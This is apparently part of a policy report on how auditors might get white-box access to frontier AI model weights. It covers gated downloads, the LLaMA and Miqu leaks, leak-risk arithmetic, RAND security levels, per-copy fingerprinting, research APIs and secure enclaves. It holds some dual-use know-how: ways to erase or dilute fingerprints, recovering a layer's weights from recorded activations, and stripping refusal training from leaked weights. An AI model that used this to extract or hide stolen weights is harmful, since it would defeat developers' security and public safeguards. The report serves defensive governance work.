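Every AlphaFold 3 file contains an identifier unique to the request, and Google keeps a time-stamped record of the download. If a copy appears online, Google can look up who received it. The identifier does not prevent copying, and a leaker who knew where to find it might be able to remove it.

The auditor also needs to know it has received the right model. A developer can supply a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and the auditor can recalculate it to confirm that the file arrived complete. But a matching hash doesn't prove that customers use the same model. To check this, the auditor can send the same prompts to its own copy and to the public API and compare the answers. Differences in software and settings make an exact match unlikely, but enough prompts would probably reveal a different model.

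Public licences set few rules for storing model weights. The AlphaGenome licence, for example, does not require encryption, a disconnected network or a record of who opens the file. Google's terms allow AlphaFold 3 recipients to share the weights within their organisation, and universities handle this differently. Boston University tells each user to request a personal copy and keep it in their own or their project's directory on the shared computing cluster. Michigan State University's *AlphaFold3* page also offers an institutional copy to users who acknowledge the terms.

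A contract for a frontier model would presumably require all of these and name the people allowed to use the machine. Encrypting the disk protects the weights if the drive is stolen, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them to run the model, so an administrator could copy them from memory. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent that.

### Returning or deleting the copy

When access ends, the recipient has to stop using the weights and delete them. If Google terminates a user's rights to AlphaGenome, the user must immediately delete every copy it possesses or controls, including modified versions and other models trained to imitate AlphaGenome. Such a broad rule would suit an audit too, because a fine-tuned copy contains nearly everything of value in the original.

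A developer cannot remotely confirm that a recipient has deleted a model's weights. Copies may remain unintentionally in backups or on a cloud provider's disks, and a dishonest recipient can keep a copy and sign a certificate saying it was deleted. Withdrawing a user's access on Hugging Face stops further downloads but does not affect files the user has already downloaded. Returning a disk doesn't prove deletion either, unless the weights were never stored anywhere else. The developer could reduce the risk by supplying a sealed machine and inspecting it afterwards.

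Deletion also stops the auditor from repeating its tests. A contract could oblige the developer to preserve the exact version and supply it again for a recheck, or let a third party hold a copy. An evaluation period of a few weeks may also end before some research can begin. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

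### What the auditor gains

With its own copy of the model, an auditor can use any tool that its contract allows and its computers can run. It does not need to wait for the developer to approve a script or add a function to an interface. If a probe gives a strange reading, the auditor can immediately check the activations in another layer, fine-tune the model and try again. It can also share all the raw data it records with colleagues, who might see only a summary if the audit were done onsite.

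The downloaded copy also stays the same. A developer can update or retire a model behind an API during an audit, and the auditor may not know whether the answers changed because of the model or the test. With a downloaded copy, the auditor can repeat a test months later using the same prompt, settings and random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). Small rounding differences between chips can still change some answers, but a second team with the same file can check most findings independently.

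A gated download also keeps the auditor's tests private, whereas the developer's logs would record tests run on its own machines. The developer sees nothing unless the contract requires reports. The updates OpenAI got from its GPT-2 partners every four weeks, for example, would have revealed part of their plans. This privacy would also help a dishonest recipient, because the developer could not see them using the model to write malicious software.

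Casper and colleagues argue that secure rooms and better interfaces can support most of the same analyses as a download. If so, a download's main advantages are privacy and a copy that the developer cannot change.

### What the auditor loses

The product that people use is more than a file of weights. The developer's service may add instructions, filters on questions and answers, and tools that let the model search the web or run code. An auditor who tests the weights alone can overstate or understate the danger.

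Suppose the downloaded model answers 30 of 100 dangerous requests, and the developer's filter would block 90% of those answers, so customers would receive three. An auditor who reported the product's failure rate as 30% would overstate it tenfold, though 30% would be the right figure for a thief who stole the weights. An auditor could also understate the risk, because a model that can only describe a cyberattack when run on the auditor's machine might be able to carry it out with the tools in the developer's product.

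Developers can send the filters and tools as well, but this exposes more of their secrets and gives the auditor more software to set up. The software that serves the model can also change some of its answers. For instance, a developer may compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, so an auditor who receives the uncompressed version is testing a slightly different model from the one on sale. An auditor who wants to make claims about the product needs API access as well as the download.

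The auditor also loses the help available on site. It cannot ask the developer's engineers in person why a training run failed, and it may have to work out fine-tuning settings by itself. A contract can require the developer to provide a contact person and the original training code, but neither comes automatically with the weights.

### The computing power an auditor needs

The largest practical obstacle may be the hardware. Frontier models run on accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations, and the weights have to fit into the accelerators' combined memory. The one-trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 2,000 GB at 16 bits.

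The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The table adds 20% for this, which is a rough assumption because long transcripts and recorded activations can take far more. The number of accelerators needed is the total memory divided by the memory of each accelerator, rounded up. At 8 bits, for example, the model needs 1,200 GB and each Nvidia H200 has 141 GB, so the auditor needs nine (1,200 ÷ 141 ≈ 8.5).

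| Accelerator | Memory of each | Needed for the weights alone, 8 bits / 16 bits | Needed with 20% extra, 8 bits / 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 13 / 25 | 15 / 30 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8 / 15 | 9 / 18 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 4 / 7 | 5 / 9 |

These chips usually come in servers of eight, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each. An auditor could run the 8-bit model on one B300 server, but would need two for the 16-bit model. These servers could run the model, but perhaps not fast enough to finish thousands of tests in a reasonable time.

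Fine-tuning can need much more memory than running the model. A common method of updating every weight keeps about 16 bytes for each one: two for the weight, two for its gradient and 12 for records that guide the next update. For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to 16,000 GB, or 56 B300s, not counting memory for the training text. Other methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so they need only somewhat more memory than running the model. An auditor with modest hardware would probably have to use these methods.

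A well-funded auditor could buy the servers, and others could rent them. But renting puts the weights on a cloud company's machines, so the developer would have to approve that company too. The developer could also lend the hardware, though the auditor would then need assurance that the machines did not send information about the tests back to the developer.

The precedents avoided most of this difficulty because the models were small. The largest GPT-2 takes about 3 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. But OPT-175B takes 350 GB, and a university department without a computing cluster would already have struggled to run it.

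### Delivery to a government site

Some government laboratories have the computing power and security that most auditors lack. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The laboratory does nuclear weapons research for the US government, and scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. OpenAI had agreed to install one of its reasoning models there with Microsoft's help, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

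Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each with at least 96 GB of accelerator memory. Eleven of them, less than half a percent of the machine, could hold the one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. Los Alamos already employs people with security clearances and guards secrets of its own.

This shows that a leading developer will let a closed model run outside its own data centres for a customer it trusts. It isn't a precedent for giving an auditor the weights, because the laboratory wants the model for research on subjects such as ageing plutonium and biological threats. The laboratory's announcement does not explain how the weights reached Venado, whether laboratory staff can inspect or alter them, or what happens to them when the agreement ends. The laboratory may only be able to send prompts to a model that OpenAI and Microsoft maintain.

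A government could still use such a site for audits, either by having its own staff examine the model or by admitting outside auditors with clearances. The developer would have less reason to fear theft than if it sent the weights to a small non-profit. But auditors on a classified network would probably need the government's permission to publish, in addition to any approval the developer required. An agency that depends on the model for its work may also not want to hear that the model is unsafe.

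## What happens when weights leak

Once weights have leaked, the developer cannot get them back, because anyone with the file can copy it. Leakers often use BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The developer can ask websites to delete the copies it finds, but it can't remove those on private machines, whose owners can upload the file again.

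Anyone who obtains leaked weights can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters, monitoring and the power to suspend an account. Refusal training remains because it is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability and trains it away, only its customers get the safer version, because the developer cannot update leaked copies.

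A thief who stole a model's weights would still need computing power and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

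### Who is harmed

The loss of trade secrets mainly hurts the developer. A competitor with the weights could sell the model under another name, build on it, or use its answers to train another model. This harm shrinks as the model ages. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats training methods and design know-how as an asset separate from the weights, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

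Misuse of a leaked model mainly hurts the public. How much harm the leak adds depends on what people can already get. A model weaker than the free ones adds almost none, while one far ahead of them gives criminals new abilities months or years before they could otherwise get them. Auditors also sometimes receive helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, and leaking one would save criminals the work of removing the refusals.

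An exact leaked copy also helps people attack the version that customers are still using. Attackers can use the copy's gradients to search for attacks in private, then send the developer's API only the inputs that worked on the copy. The developer would not see this preparation, though its filters might still block the attack. This harm mostly ends when the developer retires that version, unless later versions have the same weakness.

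### LLaMA, March 2023

Since February 2023, Meta had gated access to its LLaMA models, which had up to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reports that Meta approved researchers case by case, and Fortune (2023) reports that government organisations could also get access.

On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to download the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak was public, so Meta hardly needed to detect it. One user proposed adding a BitTorrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

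Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Boughedda reports for Investing.com. It also appears to have asked websites to remove copies. Vice quotes a notice in which Meta called one upload an unauthorised distribution of its property. That user's page went offline, but this had no effect on the torrents.

Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, which the U.S. Senate (2023) published, asked how Meta had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* quotes them as saying that the model was by then available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained'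 AI Release* quotes their view that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA, but this was a prediction, not evidence that any had.

Meta failed to contain the leak but does not seem to have suffered much from it. Fortune (2024) reports that LLaMA caught on with developers, who loved that it was free and as good as the best models. Two of Meta's research leaders wanted a wide release for its successor, Llama 2, and Meta let the public download it that July. A developer whose business depended on keeping its model closed would have been much worse off.

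### Miqu, January 2024

Mistral, a French AI company, gave one of its early models to a few selected customers so that they could start work quickly. The model had 70 billion weights and was based on Llama 2. The customers' version was quantised, meaning compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits.

In late January 2024, an account called miqudev put a model named Miqu on Hugging Face, and somebody posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder, Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. VentureBeat reports that some users suspected Mistral had secretly released it, while others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

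Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. He apparently did not try to remove it. Instead, he proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, that would credit Mistral. Commenters on the proposal praised the company for letting the files stay. One said that the model answered short questions in under a minute on a rented server costing $30 a month.

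Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the best copy had not leaked. Several commenters begged for the original 16-bit weights, because converting the leaked file back to 16 bits does not restore the lost precision. A developer could take the same precaution by sending auditors a quantised copy, as long as small differences between that copy and the product would not affect the audit.

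Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit. But Meta had chosen researchers to receive its weights and Mistral had chosen business partners, and neither group seems obviously less trustworthy than auditors. Mistral's case also shows that weights can leak even when only a few recipients have them.

### How the risk grows with each copy

Suppose that a developer sends its weights to *n* organisations, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking them within a year. Each keeps them safe with probability 1 − *p*. If the organisations are independent, all of them keep the weights safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

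probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten holders and a 1% risk each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

| Holders | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

Keeping copies for longer raises the probability of a leak, just as adding holders does. If the ten organisations in the example kept their copies for five years, the probability of a leak would be about 40%. If they deleted them after four months, it would be about 3%.

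It is unclear who counts as a holder. In April, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through a contractor's systems. It had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The case involved use of the model rather than theft of its weights, but the risk of a weight leak also grows with the number of people who have access. If 2,000 people each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%.

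Nobody knows the true value of *p*. Two well-known leaks are little help in estimating it, because we don't know how many gated copies stayed safe and because thieves may have kept other thefts secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights. Suppose nine of the ten each have a 0.1% risk and the tenth has a 10% risk. The chance of a leak is 10.8%, but it drops to 0.9% without the tenth recipient. Choosing recipients carefully can therefore matter more than limiting their number.

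The assumption that auditors leak independently is also doubtful. If several auditors use the same cloud provider or software, one flaw can expose them all. Leaks then tend to happen together, so for a given *p* the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak. In the extreme case, where either all ten auditors leak or none does, that chance is only 1%. But *p* may itself rise with the number of holders, since someone who holds one of a hundred identical copies may expect to escape blame.

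The developer's own employees already pose a risk, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If 50 employees can copy the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 4.9%. Six onsite auditors with the same access and risk would raise it to 5.4%, and auditors who cannot copy the weights would add less.

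A download also adds another copy of the weights, which may be less secure than the original. Developers themselves have not always kept weights in one place. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said AI researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

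| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login; access controls; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder; insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
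| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

RAND offers these as a guide, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits, the egress control described earlier. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect honest users, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

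In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights applies RAND's 2024 approach to methods and know-how, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining its own five security levels.

### What an auditor could meet

RAND's lists of measures allow a rough judgement of auditors, though RAND does not rate them itself. A small non-profit could reach SL1 with ordinary commercial products. SL2 would be harder because it also calls for security staff who are always available and a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, but it would probably be feasible if the non-profit rented space in a guarded data centre. SL2 does not cover leaks by insiders, such as the leak of Mistral's model.

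A small non-profit probably couldn't meet SL3. It requires an elite outside team to attack the system repeatedly and security staff with experience of skilled, persistent hackers, which could cost more than the audit. It would also remove much of the reason to download the weights, because the auditor could reach them only through a restricted interface.

Security varies more among universities. The operators of a shared computing cluster with hundreds of users would struggle to meet SL2, which requires them to monitor every copy of the weights. But some American universities do defence research and already follow NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information. SL3 includes this standard, so a separate facility that follows it could probably meet SL2 and might approach SL3.

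A government institute might reach SL4 if it could use a classified site, such as the one at Los Alamos, rather than an ordinary government office. Even classified sites can be breached, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

### How to mark each auditor's copy

A developer can at least make each copy traceable by fingerprinting it, which means building a slightly different pattern into each recipient's weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes three abilities: proving who owns a model, identifying who received a particular copy, and surviving later changes to the model. If all recipients get the same mark, the developer can use it to prove ownership but not to identify the leaker.

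Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe a recent method for marking individual copies. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. A router inside the model sends each piece of text to a few of them. The method has four steps:

1. The developer gives each recipient a code. The standard version has 16 positions with four possible symbols in each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes.
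2. For each symbol at each position, the developer trains a small change to the weights, 64 in all. The change is meant to do nothing until a prompt contains a secret phrase, such as an invented word. It then makes the router choose a particular, rarely used expert.
3. The developer adds the 16 changes that match the recipient's code to a copy of the model and sends it. For the two models that Liu and colleagues timed, adding the changes took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds.
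4. If a copy turns up, the developer enters the secret phrases and sees which experts the router chooses. Together they spell out the code. The developer can also subtract the original weights and calculate which changes remain.

If a thief offers the model only through an API, the developer can compare the API's answers with those that different codes would produce. In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues read every code correctly when they had the weights. They recovered 234 of 240 codes in full from generated text alone.

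The mark slightly changes the model that auditors are testing, which can affect their results. Marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. An auditor measuring a dangerous ability would need to know that the model was marked and check important results on the unmarked model. Marked copies also have different hashes, so two auditors cannot confirm that they have the same model by comparing hashes.

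### Whether the mark survives

A leaker can try to erase the fingerprint by changing the model, but ordinary **fine-tuning** often fails to do so. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of code positions after 300 short training steps, though a determined thief could train for much longer. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two public datasets. But *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased one older ownership mark and made another unreliable.

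**Quantisation** does less damage, because the fingerprint is spread over many weights and tends to survive rounding. Liu and colleagues could usually still read it from the weights even at two or three bits per weight, which left some of the models unusable. *Prompt2Fingerprint* and *FPEdit* (2025) also report that their fingerprints survive quantisation.

Deleting parts of the model is more effective at hiding the code from someone reading it through the router's choices. When Liu and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could recover only 69% to 77% of the code positions from those choices. They could still recover the whole code from the weights, so a developer has a strong reason to obtain the leaked file.

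In **merging**, a leaker blends the marked model with a different one, which dilutes the mark. *KinGuard*'s mark survived almost perfectly when a marked Llama 2 model was merged with one specialised in mathematics, while the two older marks quickly disappeared. However, these marks only prove ownership. The main tests by Liu and colleagues do not include merging with a different model, so it is less clear whether a mark that identifies the recipient would survive.

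**Collusion** threatens only marks that differ between recipients. If two auditors average their copies, the changes they share stay at full strength and the others drop to half. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports that simple marks in image models could identify a single leaker but failed when recipients combined their copies. Liu and colleagues choose their codes so that the combined copy can still be traced to the people who made it. The standard code identified at least one culprit in groups of up to 30 when there were 100 recipients, but only in groups of up to five when there were 10,000. Few developers would send a frontier model to as many as 100 auditors, so a leaker acting alone seems the greater worry.

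All these results come from the inventors' own tests. The largest model that Liu and colleagues marked had 30.5 billion weights. They assume that the thief cannot afford to train an imitation of the model, which would not contain the marked weights, but a government could afford to do so.

A false accusation could ruin an auditor. *ZK-Trace* points out that an older scheme, DeepMarks, does not limit the chance of a false accusation for groups of any size. Liu and colleagues therefore have the developer accuse nobody when the evidence is ambiguous. Even a perfect reading of the code shows only which copy leaked, and a hacker may have stolen that copy from an honest auditor. The developer could also make a copy with the auditor's code and leak it. A third party could prevent this by assigning the codes and preparing the copies, so that the developer never has a copy with the auditor's code.

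The developer can read a fingerprint only after finding a leaked copy, and a government or company that runs stolen weights in private may never expose one. A fingerprint may deter a recipient who fears being caught, and it can support a legal claim, but it does not protect against carelessness or theft. Mensch said that the copy of Miqu that the customer's employee leaked was watermarked.

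## Remote white-box interfaces and secure enclaves

Two technologies are meant to give auditors de facto white-box access without requiring them to visit the developer's offices or hold a copy of the weights, which they could lose. With a research API, the auditor sends analysis code to the developer's servers and gets back the results. With a secure enclave, the developer and the auditor each send their secrets to a sealed machine that neither can look inside. Both have worked on models with public weights, but no developer appears to have reported using either for white-box tests of a frontier model whose weights are secret.

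### Sending analysis code to the model

A research API accepts text, as an ordinary API does, but also accepts instructions for examining or changing the model while it runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working example, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), built mainly by researchers at Northeastern University.

A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer in PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks, with an extension called NNsight. NNsight converts the code into a list of operations, with the point in the model where each one belongs, and sends the list to NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded. The servers run the model with the researcher's operations inserted between its own steps and return only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

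In one example, the researcher gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the words "The truth is the" and sets three activations in one layer to 10. The model then continues with a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't need their own accelerators. The same method can collect gradients, alter weights and run training loops, so an auditor can use it for most of what they would do with a copy of the model.

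NDIF addresses a shortage of computing power by hosting open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which few universities can run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed.

NDIF's models are public, so it loses nothing if a researcher marks the weights themselves for saving. A developer who adapted the design for a secret model would have to screen each request and restrict the results it returns. The format probably makes screening easier, since a list of known operations is simpler to check than an arbitrary program. Some requests will still be disputed, and Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a request and have somebody adjudicate.

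### Writing tests on a mock model

Casper and colleagues describe another design, a "flexible query" API that gives the auditor complete access to mock versions of the model and its data. The auditor develops a test on these and submits the code, which then runs on the real model and data. The German research centre described earlier handles employment records in much the same way.

A mock model might have the same layers as the real one but random weights. Code that runs on the mock should run on the original, so the auditor can fix most errors without using the developer's time. But the auditor can't learn from the mock whether a test will find anything. A deception probe trained on the mock's activations won't work on the real model, so the auditor has to submit code that trains the probe during the real run, then wait to see whether it worked.

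Waiting for the developer to review each submission could severely limit an audit. If each review takes a day, an auditor with 20 business days gets at most 20 rounds, and white-box work often takes many small steps. The developer could speed this up by approving a type of test in advance and letting the auditor vary the prompts.

A realistic mock also reveals the number and width of the model's layers, which the developer may consider trade secrets. A less realistic mock reveals less, but the auditor's code is then more likely to fail on the real model. The auditor discloses information too, because the developer can read the code it is asked to run.

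### How results can reveal the weights

Keeping the weights on the server does not guarantee that they stay secret. Suppose that one layer of a model takes a list of *d* activations, *x*, and multiplies it by a square table of weights, *W*:

*y* = *Wx*.

The interface lets the auditor record *x* and *y* but never *W*. Each token the model processes supplies one such pair. Once the auditor has *d* pairs with independent inputs (none of the inputs is a combination of the others), they can set the inputs side by side as the columns of a table *X*, and the outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, and because the inputs are independent, *X* has an inverse:

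*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

With *d* = 2 this is school algebra. Call the weights in the top row of *W* *p* and *q*. The input (1, 1) produces a first output of 0.2, and the input (1, −1) produces 1.8. So

*p* + *q* = 0.2 and *p* − *q* = 1.8,

which gives *p* = 1 and *q* = −0.8. If the second outputs are 2.5 and −1.5, the same steps give a bottom row of 0.5 and 2. The auditor now has the entire layer.

For a layer 16,384 activations wide, the auditor needs 16,384 pairs, or roughly 12,000 words of varied text. At two bytes per number, the pairs take up about 1.07 GB, twice as much as the weights they reveal. The method is therefore no quicker than copying the weights, and a limit on data volume slows it just as much. It does get around a rule that forbids the auditor to export weights but allows activations.

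In real models, many layers also add a constant to each output, so the calculation needs one more pair. Rounding makes the recovered weights inexact, although extra pairs help average out the errors. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that sharing the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction. Gradients can also leak weights. In the toy model at the start, the gradient of the score with respect to *b* was *v* × *w₂*, a product of two weights.

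An auditor can also learn about a model's structure from its final scores. The last step multiplies *d* activations by a table to produce a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. However many prompts the auditor tries, at most *d* of the resulting lists of scores are independent, so an auditor who collects enough complete lists can find *d*, the model's width, by counting the independent ones. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others for an attack of this kind, which uses log-probabilities to infer details such as a model's size and architecture.

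A developer can block these calculations, but each defence costs the auditor something.

| Defence | Why it works | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse activations on the server and return only summaries, such as a probe's accuracy | *x* and *y* never leave | Rechecking raw data elsewhere; patterns that the summary hides |
| Return activations only from widely separated layers | No layer's input and output are both visible | Tracing a mechanism step by step |
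| Return fewer than *d* pairs per layer | Many different tables *W* fit the data | Training sparse autoencoders, and many probes, on the auditor's own machines |
| Round the values or add random noise | The recovered weights are inexact | Small effects; exact repetition of a result |
| Withhold log-probabilities and gradients | Removes the leaks through scores and gradients | Attacks guided by either |

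Returning only summaries seems the best starting point, because most tests end in a summary anyway. A dishonest program could hide weights in the decimals of its scores, but a thousand 16-digit scores hold less than 7 kilobytes in total, so leaking a terabyte would take about 150 million such batches. Auditors mainly lose the chance to notice something they were not looking for.

### How a secure enclave works

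With a research API, the developer controls the computer, so the developer can see every test and the auditor has to trust that the right code ran on the right model. Secure enclaves are meant to address both problems.

Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the cloud company. The manufacturer of the chips that run enclaves burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone verify signatures made with that key. While an enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that no software can read. The cloud company can inspect the memory but finds only encrypted data.

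An audit needs more than this, because two parties share the machine and each wants protection from the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), from Google, the non-profit OpenMined and three other bodies, set out a procedure in *Double Blind Evals*. It uses OpenMined's software, PySyft, and in outline works like this:

1. The parties agree on the evaluation. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its model or test set for the other to work with.
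2. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. The enclave's software should have no remote login, keyboard or screen. The party that starts it can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
3. As the software loads, the machine takes a hash of each layer before running it. The chip signs the hashes, and the result is the **hardware attestation**, a signed record of exactly which software is running. It also contains a new public key that belongs to this enclave alone.
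4. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It supplies a random number that the chip must include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them. In an earlier design, *TRUCE* (2024), each side encrypts its files with the enclave's public key. A party can also send encrypted files early and release the keys only after the check.
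6. The parties review each other's code. The test runs once both have approved it.
7. The enclave sends the results to whoever the parties chose, then shuts down. The temporary memory key is destroyed with it.

The comparison in the fourth step is useful only if the auditor knows which software each hash identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

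Reviewing each other's code is also a problem for the model's owner and the auditor, because the program that runs the model contains trade secrets and the auditor's grading program may too. The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the auditor can approve a program without reading all of it.

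### Two pilots

OpenMined first tried an enclave for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The test used public stand-ins for the model and the questions, GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The parties spent the rest reaching agreement, even though they were all on the same call and had nothing secret to protect.

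In August 2026 Google announced the first use with real secrets on both sides, a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model in its Gemini family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test set run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own set. Google does not give the model's size, but the model ran on one H100, whose 80 GB can hold at most 40 billion weights at 16 bits each.

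According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its prompts, and it then gave Google a confidential report. The pilot shows that such an evaluation can take place, but nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned nothing new about the model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". AVERI could not fully verify this. Rewriting the model's program to use only open-source parts proved too much work, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor covered by the check on approved operations. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the software and get an identical file. Trask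 and colleagues disclose all of this, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

Although both pilots ran beside the model weights, their tests were black-box and gave the auditors no deeper access than an API would have. Unlike an API, they kept the auditor's questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) singles out the auditor's privacy as the side that existing methods protect poorly.

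### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, and Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, have proposed a system that would let an auditor record and steer activations, compute gradients with respect to inputs, and see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. It would also restrict and monitor outgoing data. The project lead, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, also co-wrote the three-level access scale described earlier.

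Pour Demain tested part of this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 accelerators. The model would not fit on them at 16 bits per weight, so it presumably ran in compressed form. Pour Demain read the activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, by Tinfoil's McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), reports Pour Demain's measurements of how much the enclave's encryption slowed GLM-5.1. The slowdown was 6.7% when the model ran normally and 33.4% with vllm-lens attached. Tinfoil has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, and these percentages leave out a larger overhead.

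To save time, a server normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single command. The tool's code doesn't run during a replay, so the server has to send every instruction separately. This is slow on any machine, and slower in an enclave because the link between the processor and the accelerators is encrypted.

| Setting | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Added by the enclave |
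|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Instructions sent separately, no analysis tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Instructions sent separately, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as running the model normally on an ordinary machine. The timings seem to come from a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name. Most of the delay would also affect an auditor using the same tool onsite. They say a better design could send instructions separately only for the layers under study.

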